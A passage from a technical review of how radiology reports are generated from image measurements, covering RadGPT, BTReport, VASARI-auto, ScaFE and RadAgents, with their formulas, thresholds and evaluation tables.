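Fat lowers the density of the liver on CT. RadGPT reports a fatty liver when its mean density is below 40 Hounsfield units, and a fatty pancreas when the pancreas is less than 0.7 times as dense as the spleen.

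The 40-unit threshold is well supported for marked disease. *Non-Invasive Imaging Methods to Evaluate Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease with Fat Quantification* reports that a normal liver measures about 60 units without contrast dye, and *Dietary Patterns and Prevalent NAFLD at Year 25* links 40 units or less to a fat content above 30%. Thresholds for mild disease are higher and less settled, at 51 units in the second study and 57 in *Comparisons of Post-Load Glucose at Different Time Points*. A program that uses only the 40-unit threshold will miss many mild cases.

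These figures all apply to scans without contrast dye. The dye brightens the liver, so a fatty liver could measure well above 40 units after an injection. Bassi and colleagues include the contrast phase in their reports but describe only one threshold.

RadGPT also uses volume to detect enlarged organs. A spleen above 314.5 mL counts as large and one above 430.8 mL as massive. The team set the limit for the liver at 3,000 mL with patients as heavy as 150 kg in mind, so a small person's liver could be considerably enlarged and still be classified as normal.

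#### Tumour contact with a vessel

Doctors grade the size and local spread of a pancreatic tumour from T1 to T4, based partly on how far it wraps around nearby arteries. *Imaging diagnosis and staging of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Elbanna, Jang and Kim, 2020) defines contact with up to 180 degrees of a vessel's circumference as abutment, and anything more as encasement.

RadGPT enlarges the tumour mask by one voxel on every side, so that a tumour lying against a vessel overlaps it. It then isolates the main branch of the vessel, lines it up with one axis of the scan, and computes at each point along it

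$$\text{contact angle} = 360^\circ \times \frac{\text{vessel border voxels touching the tumour}}{\text{all vessel border voxels}}$$

If the largest angle reaches 180 degrees for any of three arteries (the coeliac, superior mesenteric or common hepatic), the tumour is T4. Otherwise the stage depends on size, with T1 up to 2 cm, T2 up to 4 cm and T3 above that.

The angle is measured in coarse steps. If voxels are 0.8 mm wide, an artery 7 mm wide has a border of about 27 voxels, so each voxel adds about 13 degrees. When 13 voxels touch the tumour, the angle is 173 degrees, and one more raises it to 187 degrees, which makes the tumour T4. Enlarging the tumour mask also causes some tumours to be counted as touching the vessel when a thin gap separates them.

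Elbanna and colleagues report that encasement of an artery on CT has a specificity of 98% for invasion but a sensitivity of at most 80%. Encasement is therefore rarely seen in uninvaded arteries, but it is absent in at least a fifth of invaded ones.

A correct T stage doesn't settle whether a surgeon can remove the tumour. Bassi and colleagues treat T4 as unresectable, but the US guidelines that Elbanna and colleagues summarise class some tumours touching only the common hepatic artery as borderline. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation of the 8th Edition AJCC Staging System for the Clinical Staging* that T stage doesn't account for veins, so a tumour that has blocked a vein beyond repair can still count as early. A report that gives the angle for each vessel is more useful to a surgeon than one that gives only the stage.

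Kang and colleagues also compared the full stage from scans with the stage found at surgery in 150 patients. The two matched in 54 (36%). Most mismatches occurred because the scans had missed cancer in the lymph nodes, which more precise tumour masks would not fix.

#### Heart width

The cardiothoracic ratio compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest on an X-ray. *RadAgents* gives this method. Software finds the row of pixels where the heart mask is widest and measures the heart there. It then measures the distance between the outer edges of the lungs on the same row:

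$$\text{cardiothoracic ratio} = \frac{\text{heart width}}{\text{chest width}}$$

A ratio above 0.5 suggests an enlarged heart. Both widths are in pixels, so the units cancel and the program doesn't need the pixel spacing. But the row where it measures the chest can change the result. For example, if the heart is 140 mm wide and the chest is 270 mm wide on that row but 290 mm at its widest point, the ratio is abnormal (0.52) with the first chest width and normal (0.48) with the second.

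The threshold of 0.5 applies to X-rays in which the beam enters through the back. When it enters through the front, as with most bedside machines, the heart is further from the detector and looks larger. *CARE-X* (2026) uses a different threshold for each view. *X-Ragent* (2026) measures only the standard back-to-front view and reports a category instead of the raw number.

A measured ratio can reverse a model's conclusion. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) gives one example, chosen by the system's developers, in which the software measured a normal ratio of 0.42, while MedGemma estimated about 0.6 and diagnosed an enlarged heart.

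The same masks support other checks. *RadAgents* measures the angle at which the windpipe divides, with a normal range of 40 to 80 degrees. It also grades fluid around the lungs as small if it reaches less than a quarter of the lung's height and large if it reaches more than half.

#### Midline shift

A tumour or bleed can push the brain sideways, which is a sign of raised pressure inside the skull. Radiologists measure the shift on the slice where the central structures have moved furthest, but they have no standard rule for choosing that slice, so their results vary.

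Heras Rivera and Chen instead drew the midline by hand on an atlas. A neural network warps the atlas to fit the patient's brain, and the midline bends with it. On each slice, the program also draws a straight line between the front and back ends of the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain. The shift at a midline point *p* is its distance from that line:

$$\text{shift}(p) = \frac{|(B - F) \times (p - F)|}{|B - F|}$$

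where *F* and *B* are the front and back ends and × is the cross product. With 1 mm voxels, take *F* = (88, 20), *B* = (92, 180) and a midline point at (97, 100). The shift is 1,120 / 160 = 7.0 mm. If the program ignored the slight tilt of the head and measured from a vertical line through *F*, it would get 9 mm.

Compared with the radiologists' reports, the average error was 1.2 mm, with a standard deviation of 2.6 mm, so some errors were several millimetres. Errors of that size matter when the shift is near 5 mm, because BTReport's instructions treat a shift below about 5 mm as no shift, although the report still gives the number.

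### VASARI, a vocabulary for brain tumours

Some features have no natural unit, and two radiologists may describe them in different words. VASARI (Visually AcceSAble Rembrandt Images) is a fixed vocabulary that researchers developed in 2010, for a US cancer research programme, to describe gliomas, a common type of brain tumour. It covers the tumour's location, its effect on nearby tissue, and the proportions of its parts, such as dead tissue, swelling (oedema) and areas that brighten with contrast dye. Radiologists choose from set answers. For proportions, *Assessing inter-rater reliability of MRI features in glioma* lists bands such as under 5%, 6–33%, 34–67% and 68–95%.

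Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2024) wrote *VASARI-auto*, software that computes 15 of the features from tumour masks alone. It omits bleeding and some other features because they require the original images. It also omits cysts, because standard tumour masks don't label them and the team thought any guess would be unreliable. The program takes about 3 seconds per patient, or 15 seconds if it also has to draw the mask. Neuroradiologists scoring by hand took more than 5 minutes.

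The team tested it on 100 patients. Agreement between the software and the neuroradiologists averaged a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.49 between two neuroradiologists. The second figure comes from only 13 scans, so the comparison is rough. The software agreed closely with the radiologists on which side of the brain the tumour was on (0.93) and on its location (0.75), but not on the proportion of tumour that doesn't brighten with dye (−0.16) or the proportion of oedema (0.02).

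Much of that disagreement is about definitions, since radiologists differ on which tissue around a tumour is oedema and which is tumour. Suppose an abnormal area of 60 mL contains 12 mL that brightens with dye, 6 mL of other tumour and 42 mL that the mask calls oedema. If a radiologist counts 20 mL of the oedema as tumour, the shares change as follows:

| | By the mask | By the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
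| Tumour that doesn't brighten | 10% (band 6–33%) | 43% (band 34–67%) |
| Oedema | 70% (band 68–95%) | 37% (band 34–67%) |

Both answers move to a different band, although the scan is the same and the arithmetic is correct.

The two neuroradiologists agreed well on involvement of the cortex, the brain's outer layer (0.71), but the software hardly agreed with them (0.11), and definitions don't obviously explain why. BTReport, which uses a modified VASARI-auto with its own anatomical maps, matched radiologists' reports on this feature in about 80% of cases. That is a simple match rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.11.

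When Ruffle and colleagues ran the software on two different sets of masks, the results agreed almost perfectly (0.94), which shows that the software is consistent but not that its measurements are accurate. The features also predicted survival at least as well as the radiologists' scores, explaining 23% to 25% of the variation compared with 21%. The small difference means little because the team fitted and tested those models on the same 100 patients.

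The vocabulary is still changing. *VASARI 2.0* (Negro, Gemini and colleagues, 2024) proposes new ranges for its scores, so a stored answer needs to include the version as well as the band.

Heras Rivera and Chen checked whether BTReport's 22 features, many of them from VASARI, match what radiologists write about. They used a language model to sort the statements in one hospital's reports into topics. Of the 22 features, 21 matched one of the 35 most common topics, and 11 predicted how long patients lived. BTReport can't measure some common topics, such as how water moves through the tumour, which shows up only on a type of MRI scan that BTReport doesn't use.

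## How does a language model write a report from measurements?

Software that measures a scan produces a list of named values, but a doctor needs sentences. In the systems below, a language model arranges the facts supplied by code and puts them into sentences. Some systems also let the model interpret the facts, for instance by naming a likely diagnosis.

This is an invented record for the liver cyst:

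```
lesion: 1 of 1
location: liver, segment VI (100%)
longest diameter: 22 mm
perpendicular diameter: 21 mm
mean density: 8 HU (no contrast)
margin: sharp
change since last scan: 0 mm in 12 months
patient risk group: low
```

The same record can become quite different text.

| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Code fills a template | "Lesion 1. Location: segment VI. Size: 2.2 × 2.1 cm. Density: 8 HU. Margin: sharp. Change: none." |
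| A language model words the facts | "A sharply defined 2.2 × 2.1 cm lesion in segment VI of the liver has a density of 8 HU and has not changed in a year." |
| A language model also interprets them | The same sentence, then "This is most likely a simple cyst and needs no follow-up." |

A template cannot alter a value, but it can report only what its designers expected. A language model writes more naturally, but it can convert 22 mm to centimetres incorrectly or leave out the density. When it interprets the measurements, it adds a conclusion that no code has computed. For example, "simple cyst" fits the liver guidance for a low-risk patient, but the model could apply the same rule to a patient with cancer. None of these methods can add a lesion that the segmentation software missed.

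Systems differ in how much of the writing they give to a language model. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), a trained model predicts a sequence of structured findings from a liver MRI, and fixed templates rather than a language model turn them into a report. In *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 starts from another patient's report and can only replace, insert or delete single sentences. Each edit must cite an answer from a separate image model.

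In *DL3M*, Hasan, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models a classifier's label for a stomach image and asked about causes, treatment and follow-up. None matched the experts' reasoning consistently, and even the best changed their reasoning when the prompt changed. A correct label therefore doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation. RadGPT and BTReport require much less of the language model.

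### RadGPT

Bassi and colleagues built RadGPT to write reports for a public collection of 9,262 abdominal CT scans. The fully automatic version, which skips the radiologists' corrections to the masks, works like this:

1. Trained models segment the tumours, organs and vessels, and code measures them.
2. Code puts the measurements into a template that radiologists designed. This structured report gives each tumour's size, volume, density and location, and the stage of a pancreatic cancer with the reasons for it.
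3. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the structured report in the style of a particular hospital. Its prompt includes ten reports by that hospital's radiologists and an instruction not to change any diagnosis or detail.
4. The language model extracts the diagnoses and numbers from both versions and compares them. It has to correct anything that differs and delete any diagnosis that the structured report lacks.

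Radiologists describe a pancreatic tumour differently from a liver tumour, so RadGPT picks example reports that match the new patient. Another language model first sorts the hospital's reports by the organ with the tumour. The check in step 4 uses the same kind of model that could have made the mistake. A program that compared the numbers in the two versions would test the sizes more strictly, but not the wording around them.

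RadGPT can also merge its structured report with a radiologist's notes. The template covers tumours and a few organ abnormalities, while the notes cover many other diseases. The team made 240 merged reports covering 66 diagnoses. Merging is also useful because notes can leave out measurements. In one set, 63 notes mentioned a tumour, but none gave its size.

The template largely removes the problem of missing detail. In 90 radiologists' reports from a hospital at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), 63% gave a diameter for every tumour they mentioned, and none gave a volume or a density. RadGPT's reports always gave all three, because the code fills every slot in the template. The numbers can still be wrong, or describe a tumour that doesn't exist.

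#### Tumour detection

Bassi and colleagues compared automatic RadGPT reports with those of five end-to-end CT models. A language model identified the organs with reported tumours in each report, and the team compared these findings with the reference reports. The external test used UCSF scans, which none of the systems had been trained on. It included 385 small (up to 2 cm) pancreatic tumours, 50 small and 219 large kidney tumours, and 142 small and 301 large liver tumours, plus 244 negative cases for each organ.

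Each cell gives the sensitivity for small tumours, the sensitivity for large tumours, and the specificity, which is the share of patients without a tumour whose report mentions none. All figures are rounded percentages.

| UCSF scans | Pancreas | Kidney | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGPT | 77 / none / 77 | 92 / 97 / 78 | 80 / 89 / 73 |
| CT-CHAT | 28 / none / 73 | 24 / 30 / 75 | 5 / 4 / 94 |
| CT2Rep | 2 / none / 97 | 4 / 10 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
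| M3D | 3 / none / 98 | 15 / 13 / 86 | 11 / 17 / 87 |
| Merlin | 8 / none / 100 | 8 / 9 / 100 | 9 / 19 / 100 |
| RadFM | 0 / none / 100 | 8 / 7 / 91 | 11 / 11 / 85 |

Several of the end-to-end models barely distinguished patients with tumours from those without. CT-CHAT reported a kidney tumour in 24% of patients with a small one, 30% of those with a large one and 25% of those with none. Merlin gave no false positives on these scans, but it missed more than 80% of the tumours. RadGPT found most tumours of every type, but also reported tumours in about a quarter of the patients who had none.

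RadGPT's results were less impressive on 10% of the team's own collection, held back for testing.

| Team's own collection | Pancreas | Kidney | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGPT | 67 / 82 / 93 | 55 / 93 / 52 | 40 / 97 / 64 |
| CT-CHAT | 67 / 52 / 61 | 31 / 33 / 74 | 6 / 3 / 95 |
| CT2Rep | 0 / 0 / 93 | 37 / 39 / 70 | 36 / 49 / 70 |
| M3D | 0 / 7 / 97 | 8 / 16 / 84 | 9 / 13 / 86 |
| Merlin | 33 / 52 / 72 | 28 / 46 / 87 | 30 / 41 / 96 |
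| RadFM | 0 / 0 / 100 | 4 / 6 / 96 | 3 / 6 / 94 |

RadGPT still found far more of the large tumours. For small liver tumours, though, its sensitivity of 40% was close to its false-alarm rate of 36%, so a positive report told a doctor almost nothing. Its kidney specificity of 52% means false alarms in about 380 of the 791 negative cases, compared with about 98 correct detections. Only about one in five of its reports of a kidney tumour was right. (CT-CHAT and CT2Rep had trained on other scans from this collection, which should have helped them on this test.)

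The scoring method works by organ, so a report that misses the real liver tumour but describes a false one in the same organ still counts as a detection. Radiologists checked the scoring model on 447 reports and found 18 errors. In all 18, the model recorded a tumour that the report did not describe, which may have lowered the specificities a little.

Restyling the structured reports did not change their diagnostic results, so Bassi and colleagues published only one set. The advantage over the end-to-end models came from the segmentation step. This is plausible because a segmentation model learns from masks that show exactly which voxels are tumour, while an end-to-end model learns from only a few sentences about a whole scan.

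#### Sizes and stages

A radiologist checked RadGPT's structured reports on 23 UCSF scans. Of the 41 tumours reported, 31 were real (76%). Most of the false ones were in the pancreas, where 8 of 16 were false. RadGPT's size was within 10% of the radiologist's measurement for 29 of the 31 real tumours. In the MedVision test, the model trained to measure came within 10% for about a quarter of lesions. The two tests used different images, though, and the RadGPT sample is small and leaves out the tumours RadGPT missed.

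RadGPT gave the correct stage to 30 of 42 patients with pancreatic cancer (71%) and was off by one stage for the other 12. None of these patients had a T4 tumour, so the test provides little evidence about how well the rule for contact with arteries works.

### BTReport

BTReport gives the language model a similar job for brain tumours, but without a template in between. The prompt contains the record of features, example findings from real reports and a list of rules. Any number in the report must come from the supplied values. The report should cover 10 to 20 findings, including the midline shift, the lesion's size and location, and any swelling, and must not mention diffusion or other kinds of MRI scan that the software did not use.

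Heras Rivera and Chen tested this on 129 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, from the University of Washington Medical Center. They ran two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 70B, locally so that no patient data went to a cloud service.

They compared BTReport with two earlier systems that also start from masks:

- **AutoRG-Brain** marks abnormal regions and matches them to named parts of the brain. A vision-language model trained on reports then describes each region. Its descriptions are mostly comparative, such as "enlarged" or "high signal".
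- **Seg-to-Exp** is the system from *From segmentation to explanation*, by Valerio, Trufanova and colleagues (2025). It lays the tumour mask over a brain atlas and calculates how much of the tumour lies in each region. A language model receives these shares as structured data, with prompt limits intended to prevent invented facts, and writes an explanation.

#### Factuality scores

The factuality score, TBFact, uses a language model to split each report into claims and compare them with the radiologist's. Precision is the share of generated claims that match the radiologist's report, recall is the share of the radiologist's claims that the generated report covers, and F1 combines the two. The table shows averages over the 129 patients.

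| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTReport, gpt-oss, newer masks | 0.412 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| BTReport, gpt-oss, older masks | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.313 |
| BTReport, Llama, older masks | 0.377 | 0.274 | 0.295 |
| AutoRG-Brain | 0.282 | 0.186 | 0.196 |
| Seg-to-Exp | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.098 |

The older masks came from DeepMedic, an established segmentation model, and the newer ones from the winner of a 2023 brain tumour competition. Changing the masks raised F1 by 0.046, while changing the language model on the same masks changed it by only 0.018. Scores vary a lot between patients, so both differences are imprecise. Baharoon and colleagues similarly found that a slightly larger or better language model did not significantly improve the reports of end-to-end CT models.

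The newer masks cut the average error in the number of lesions from 1.48 to 0.41. They did not help with everything.

| Feature | Older masks | Newer masks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lesions (average error) | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| Midline shift (average error) | 1.26 mm | 1.21 mm |
| Tumour volume (average error) | 1.80 cm³ | 2.00 cm³ |
| Side of the brain (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ventricles (accuracy) | 56% | 52% |

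Lesion counts are less accurate than volumes, probably because a stray speck in a mask adds a whole lesion to the count but almost nothing to the volume. BTReport was right only about half the time about whether a tumour was squeezing the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. A language model that follows the record will repeat any errors in it in good clinical prose.

#### One patient's reports

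Heras Rivera and Chen print reports for a patient with a large tumour in the right temporal lobe.

| Report | Size | Midline shift |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 6.8 × 4.4 × 4.8 cm | 14 mm to the left |
| BTReport, gpt-oss | 7.1 × 5.6 × 5.3 cm | 12 mm to the left |
| BTReport, Llama | 7.1 × 5.6 × 5.3 cm | 12 mm to the left |
| AutoRG-Brain | 8.2 × 11.1 × 8.2 cm | To the left, no figure |
| Seg-to-Exp | None | None |

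The two language models in BTReport gave identical measurements because they had the same record. The main practical benefit of separating measurement from writing is that changing the language model does not change the numbers. The numbers can still be wrong, and here the tumour's width was 27% larger than the radiologist's figure. Both models also wrote that the shift was at the level of "the falx cerebri above", an odd phrase that they probably copied from the record.

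The two models did differ in their interpretation. Llama wrote that the ventricles were asymmetrical. The gpt-oss model wrote that the tumour had compressed the right ventricle and gave invasion of the ventricle's lining as the cause. The record has separate fields for asymmetry and invasion, and a large mass can compress a ventricle without invading it. The model seems to have supplied the causal link itself, even though the prompt told it not to state anything it could not directly infer.

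#### How far the comparison goes

BTReport clearly beat the two other systems, which suggests that the choice of features matters. Seg-to-Exp also gives a language model measured features, but they describe only which brain regions the tumour overlaps, while BTReport's include most of what radiologists usually mention. Seg-to-Exp scored lowest, so the comparison doesn't show that measured features are better than a model reading the image directly. Heras Rivera and Chen also did not test a current general-purpose vision-language model on the same scans.

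BTReport also had an advantage in style. Its prompt included real findings sections and specified which topics to cover. AutoRG-Brain was trained on other reports. Seg-to-Exp is not designed to write like a radiologist, and its developers judged its reports on readability, variety of vocabulary, coherence and coverage.

Examples alone can bring a generated text closer to a radiologist's, even when the facts stay the same. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the findings from 599 chest CT reports and asked them to write the impressions. Adding impressions from similar cases to the prompt improved the match with the originals. They measured wording, not factual accuracy, so their result explains BTReport's lead on text-similarity scores better than its lead on TBFact. But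 examples can also raise TBFact, because a model that knows which topics a hospital's reports cover will match more of their claims. Testing BTReport with only the examples or only the features would separate the effects of the two.

Even the best version of BTReport left about 65% of the radiologists' claims unmatched. Some of these concern diffusion or small bleeds, which BTReport cannot detect. About 59% of its own claims had no match in the radiologists' reports, although this doesn't make them false. The shorter version of the BTReport prompt states that real reports usually contain 7 to 10 facts, while the full version sets a target of 10 to 20. If a generated report makes 16 correct statements and the radiologist's report makes 8, precision can be at most 50%.

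Radiologists could judge whether an unmatched statement is wrong or just extra. Heras Rivera and Chen built a web tool for this, in which doctors read reports without knowing which system wrote them. They answer questions about invented findings, missing features and whether they would use the report as a first draft. The paper does not include any ratings yet.

### Predicted attributes and the image together

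Other systems give the language model both the features and the image. *A Clinically-Grounded Two-Stage Framework for Renal CT Report Generation* (Liang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this for kidney lesions. A trained network takes one CT slice and predicts eight attributes, including the lesion's side, size and density. A fine-tuned vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then writes one sentence from the predicted attributes and the slice.

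The network predicts these features from the picture rather than measuring them from a mask, and many of its predictions are poor. It placed the lesion on the correct side of the body 72% of the time, while BTReport's masks gave the correct side of the brain for every patient. Its typical error in size was about 1 cm, for lesions that averaged 1.7 cm. Always answering 1.7 cm would have given a typical error of about 1.2 cm. The team had just 130 labelled lesions from 97 patients and compared the network only with random guessing.

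The prompt that Liang, Fan and colleagues print raises a second problem. Its feature list gives a size of 1.78 cm and classifies the lesion as not a mass, but the target sentence describes a mass of 3.6 × 3.4 × 2.9 cm that has grown into a nearby muscle. The team trained the model on pairs of this form. If the list and the sentence disagree in many pairs, training rewards the model for ignoring the list and stating details that the list doesn't contain. The model might learn to read those details from the slice or to make up plausible ones.

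The generated sentences scored 22 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a modest overlap with the radiologists' wording. The team did not test the writer with the slice alone or the list alone, so it is unclear what each contributed.

### Image, features or both

A clean test would give the same language model the image alone, the features alone, and both together, then score all three reports the same way. Published tests of this kind with real measurements, such as diameters and densities, are hard to find. The closest ones use labels predicted by a classifier instead.

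*RaDialog* (2023) compared chest X-ray reports from a language model given the image, a list of findings from a classifier, or both. Each input improved the reports, and using both worked best.

In *SelfCue*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a model that writes chest CT reports from the image and trained it further to accept a sentence listing predicted abnormalities. Adding the list raised the model's average F1 for 18 abnormalities from 0.395 to 0.430. When they retrained everything three times on slightly less data, the gain almost vanished (0.424 to 0.430). They did not test reports written from the features alone.

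A method that makes the model rely more on the list raised F1 to 0.481. It generates each word twice, with and without the list, and favours the words that the list makes more likely. With an error-free list, the same method reached 0.869, so most of the remaining error came from the list rather than the writing.

The model also reported less of what the list left out.

| How often the report mentions an abnormality that is | Image only | Image and list |
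|---|---|---|
| On the list and present | 51% | 70% |
| On the list but absent | 39% | 61% |
| Present but not on the list | 15% | 4% |

Given both the image and the list, this model mostly repeated the list's errors and left out findings the list lacked. A short list of measured features could have a similar effect. For example, a report that gives a precise size for one lesion might be less likely to mention another.

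Liang, Yang and colleagues used a probe to read the abnormalities on the list from the model's own internal numbers, so the list contained no information from outside the model. The probe had an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.739 for the model's finished reports. The model was therefore encoding abnormalities that it failed to write down, which is direct evidence from CT for the explanation that detail can reach a model and go unused. This evidence only concerns whether an abnormality is present, though, and a model could encode that a nodule exists without encoding its diameter.

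Adding more features sometimes helps only slightly. In *Cross-Modal Clinical Knowledge Integration for Mammography Report Generation* (2026), image features alone gave an F1 of 74.6% for findings, and adding patient-level features raised it to 75.3%. Image features alone also did better than either of the other two feature types alone.

An older result points the other way. *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases* tested GPT-4 on written eye cases. The model diagnosed 47.9% correctly from the text alone, 38.4% with the images added, and 49.3% with both the images and written descriptions of them added. The descriptions made up for the drop caused by the images, but accuracy was not significantly higher than with text alone. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, and diagnosing a case is a different task from writing a report.

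Labels also can't supply numbers. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) uses a classifier's output to guide the language model that writes the report. The model correctly identified conditions such as fluid around the lungs, but some of its remaining failures involved abnormalities that the radiologist had described with specific measurements. The label "Nodule: present" is enough for a language model to mention a nodule, but to write "9 mm" the model still has to find the size in the image or guess it.

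## Can the language model decide what to measure?

RadGPT and BTReport measure the same features in every scan, because people chose them in advance. A fixed list suits a tumour with an established staging rule, but it can't cover every finding a doctor might ask about. A language model could help choose the features at three points.

| When | What the language model does |
|---|---|
| Before any image arrives | Writes measuring code that then runs unchanged on every image |
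| While reading an image | Picks tools one step at a time |
| After a report exists | Writes and runs code to check the report's numbers |

In the systems that researchers have built so far, people still make most of the choices.

### Writing the measuring code once

Wang and Ye (2026), in *When LLMs Analyze Scars*, used GPT-4 to write code that helps distinguish keloids from hypertrophic scars, two kinds of raised scar that look alike but that doctors treat differently. Keloids grow beyond the original wound and often return after treatment, while hypertrophic scars stay within it and often shrink without treatment.

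Wang and Ye call their method ScaFE. They worked with a plastic surgeon to write a prompt that tells GPT-4 to act as a scar specialist, follow two scales that doctors use to grade scars, and return a Python function that always gives the same output for the same photograph. GPT-4 never received a photograph. Wang and Ye ran the code on sample images to check that it worked and returned the right number of values, and they sent any error message back to GPT-4. One or two rounds of this were usually enough.

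The finished code finds the scar by its colour contrast with the surrounding skin and then computes between 10 and 20 numbers.

| Group | What the code computes | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Redness and lightness compared with nearby healthy skin, and how unevenly the colour is spread | Blood supply and pigment |
| Texture | Fine brightness patterns, the sharpness of brightness changes, and disorder | Roughness and stiffness |
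| Shape | How far the outline departs from a smooth, compact form | Spread beyond the wound |
| Combined scores | A weighted sum of colour and texture, and an estimate of one clinical scale | Overall severity |

For example, the code computes redness as

$$\text{redness} = \frac{\mu_{\text{scar}} - \mu_{\text{skin}}}{\sigma_{\text{skin}}}$$

where *μ* is the average value on a green-to-red colour axis and *σ* is the standard deviation. If the scar averages 28 and the nearby skin averages 16 with a standard deviation of 4, the redness is 3. The shape features are all ratios, so the code doesn't need to know the scale of the photograph.

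Some of these numbers only loosely match what doctors assess. A keloid is a scar that has grown beyond the original wound, but a photograph doesn't show where that wound ended. Doctors also judge stiffness by touch. One shape feature is the square of the perimeter divided by 4π times the area, which is 1 for a circle. A straight surgical scar 40 mm long and 10 mm wide scores 2.0, so it counts as irregular even if it hasn't spread.

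GPT-4 also had little left to decide, because Wang and Ye's published prompt template already lists the four groups and most of the features in them. GPT-4 mainly turned that list into working code.

#### Why the results can't rank the methods

Wang and Ye passed the numbers to a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They compared it with several alternatives.

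| Method | Accuracy (± spread between test groups) |
|---|---|
| ScaFE | 0.73 ± 0.19 |
| Random features | 0.69 ± 0.16 |
| Code from a prompt without the medical criteria | 0.68 ± 0.16 |
| Features designed by hand | 0.66 ± 0.20 |
| ResNet-18, a neural network trained on the photographs | 0.61 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4V, shown the photographs directly | 0.60 ± 0.24 |

ScaFE came first, but the dataset had only 40 photographs, 20 of each kind, which took ten months to collect and label. Wang and Ye split them into five groups of eight and tested on each group after training on the other four. One photograph therefore changes a group's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. For a method that is right 73% of the time, chance alone would produce a spread of about 16 percentage points between groups of eight, so most of the reported spread comes from the groups being so small.

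An accuracy of 0.73 means about 29 correct photographs out of 40, and 0.60 means 24. The 95% confidence interval for 29 out of 40 runs from about 57% to 84%, which includes the score of every method in the table. Wang and Ye repeated the test with three random seeds, but this doesn't make up for the small number of photographs. A study would need roughly 200 photographs per method to reliably detect a true difference between 73% and 60%, or somewhat fewer if every method were tested on the same ones. It would need about 2,000 per method to distinguish 73% from 69%.

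The random features are a bigger problem for ScaFE than GPT-4V is, because they scored within two photographs of ScaFE. Wang and Ye don't explain how they made these features. Numbers unrelated to the photographs should score about 50%, so either the random features carried some information about the scars or they scored 69% by luck, which is possible with only 40 photographs. In either case, the experiment can't show that the clinical knowledge in the prompt improved the result.

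Wang and Ye also had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 generate the code five times each, and accuracy stayed between 0.72 and 0.74. This is good evidence that the method is repeatable, but all ten versions used the same 40 photographs. Whatever the ranking, the method has practical advantages, since a doctor can read the code and the photographs never have to leave the hospital.

### Choosing tools for each image

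Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *MedRAX*, the forerunner of the tool-using systems described here. Its language model answers questions about chest X-rays by calling specialised programs in a loop. It works out what it needs, runs a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. The team also made ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 questions from clinical cases, on which MedRAX beat both general-purpose and specialised models. Two later systems, RadAgents and RadAgent, developed the idea further.

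#### RadAgents for chest X-rays

*RadAgents* divides the work among seven agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. By default, they all run on Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

1. An orchestrator reads the question, looks for a matching workflow that the developers wrote in advance, and sends goals to the relevant specialists.
2. Up to five specialists work in parallel. They cover the airway, the lungs, the heart and vessels, the diaphragm, and everything else.
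3. Each specialist picks tools to reach its goal, guided by instructions that pair a series of tools with a threshold.
4. A synthesizer compares the results, deals with disagreements and writes the answer.

| Job | Tools |
|---|---|
| Marking up to 157 anatomical structures | CXAS |
| Marking an abnormality or device named in text | BiomedParse |
| Drawing a box around a described finding | MAIRA-2 |
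| Measuring distances, widths and angles | Python scripts |
| Answering questions about the image | MedGemma, CheXagent |
| Estimating the probability of each disease | A DenseNet-121 classifier |
| Drafting a report | CheXpert Plus generator, MAIRA-2 |

The developers' workflows determine most of what gets measured. For an enlarged heart, the specialist runs the script for the heart-to-chest ratio. For a collapsed lung, the workflow has MedGemma estimate from the relevant part of the image whether the collapse is small, moderate or large. A size in the final answer can therefore be a vision-language model's visual estimate instead of a measurement.

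When no workflow fits, the agents choose their own steps. This happened for only 2% of report-writing tasks, where missing measurements matter most, compared with 10% of questions in the CheXbench benchmark and 18% of those in ChestAgentBench.

In one published example, the user asks whether the windpipe is in the midline. The orchestrator activates only the airway specialist, which runs a tool that checks the windpipe's position. The tool marks the windpipe successfully but wrongly classifies it as central based on the centre of the mask. The synthesizer then sends the question to a vision-language model, which answers that the windpipe deviates to the right.

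To settle the disagreement, the synthesizer retrieves the three most similar X-rays from other patients, with their reports. The windpipe was displaced to the right in two of those patients and central in the third, so the system answers that this patient's windpipe is displaced to the right.

The developers count this answer as correct, but no step measured the displacement, and other patients' windpipes are weak evidence about this patient's. The synthesizer's explanation for the tool's mistake was that the patient may have been turned slightly. Turning can also make a central windpipe look displaced, so it could also explain a mistake by the vision-language model. *RadAgents* describes a finer check that compares the windpipe with the spine at several vertebrae, which would have been a more direct test. The synthesizer can weigh the tools' results against each other, but it can't send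 a faulty mask back for correction.

Tools or specialists conflicted in 38 of 100 sampled cases, and the default synthesizer resolved only 17 of these conflicts. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters resolved 10, and a larger one with 30 billion resolved 23. When three cases were retrieved, 62% of retrieved cases improved the answer and 14% made it worse. Retrieving more cases raised both percentages, so three is a compromise.

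The full system scored highest on all three main tests. The last column shows how well the reports matched the radiologists' on a list of common findings.

| System | ChestAgentBench accuracy | CheXbench accuracy | Findings in reports (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, a chest X-ray model | 39.5% | 64.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.5% | 22.4% |
| One agent choosing its own tools, as in MedRAX | 61.3% | 68.0% | 44.9% |
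| One agent with the workflows | 63.5% | 71.0% | 45.5% |
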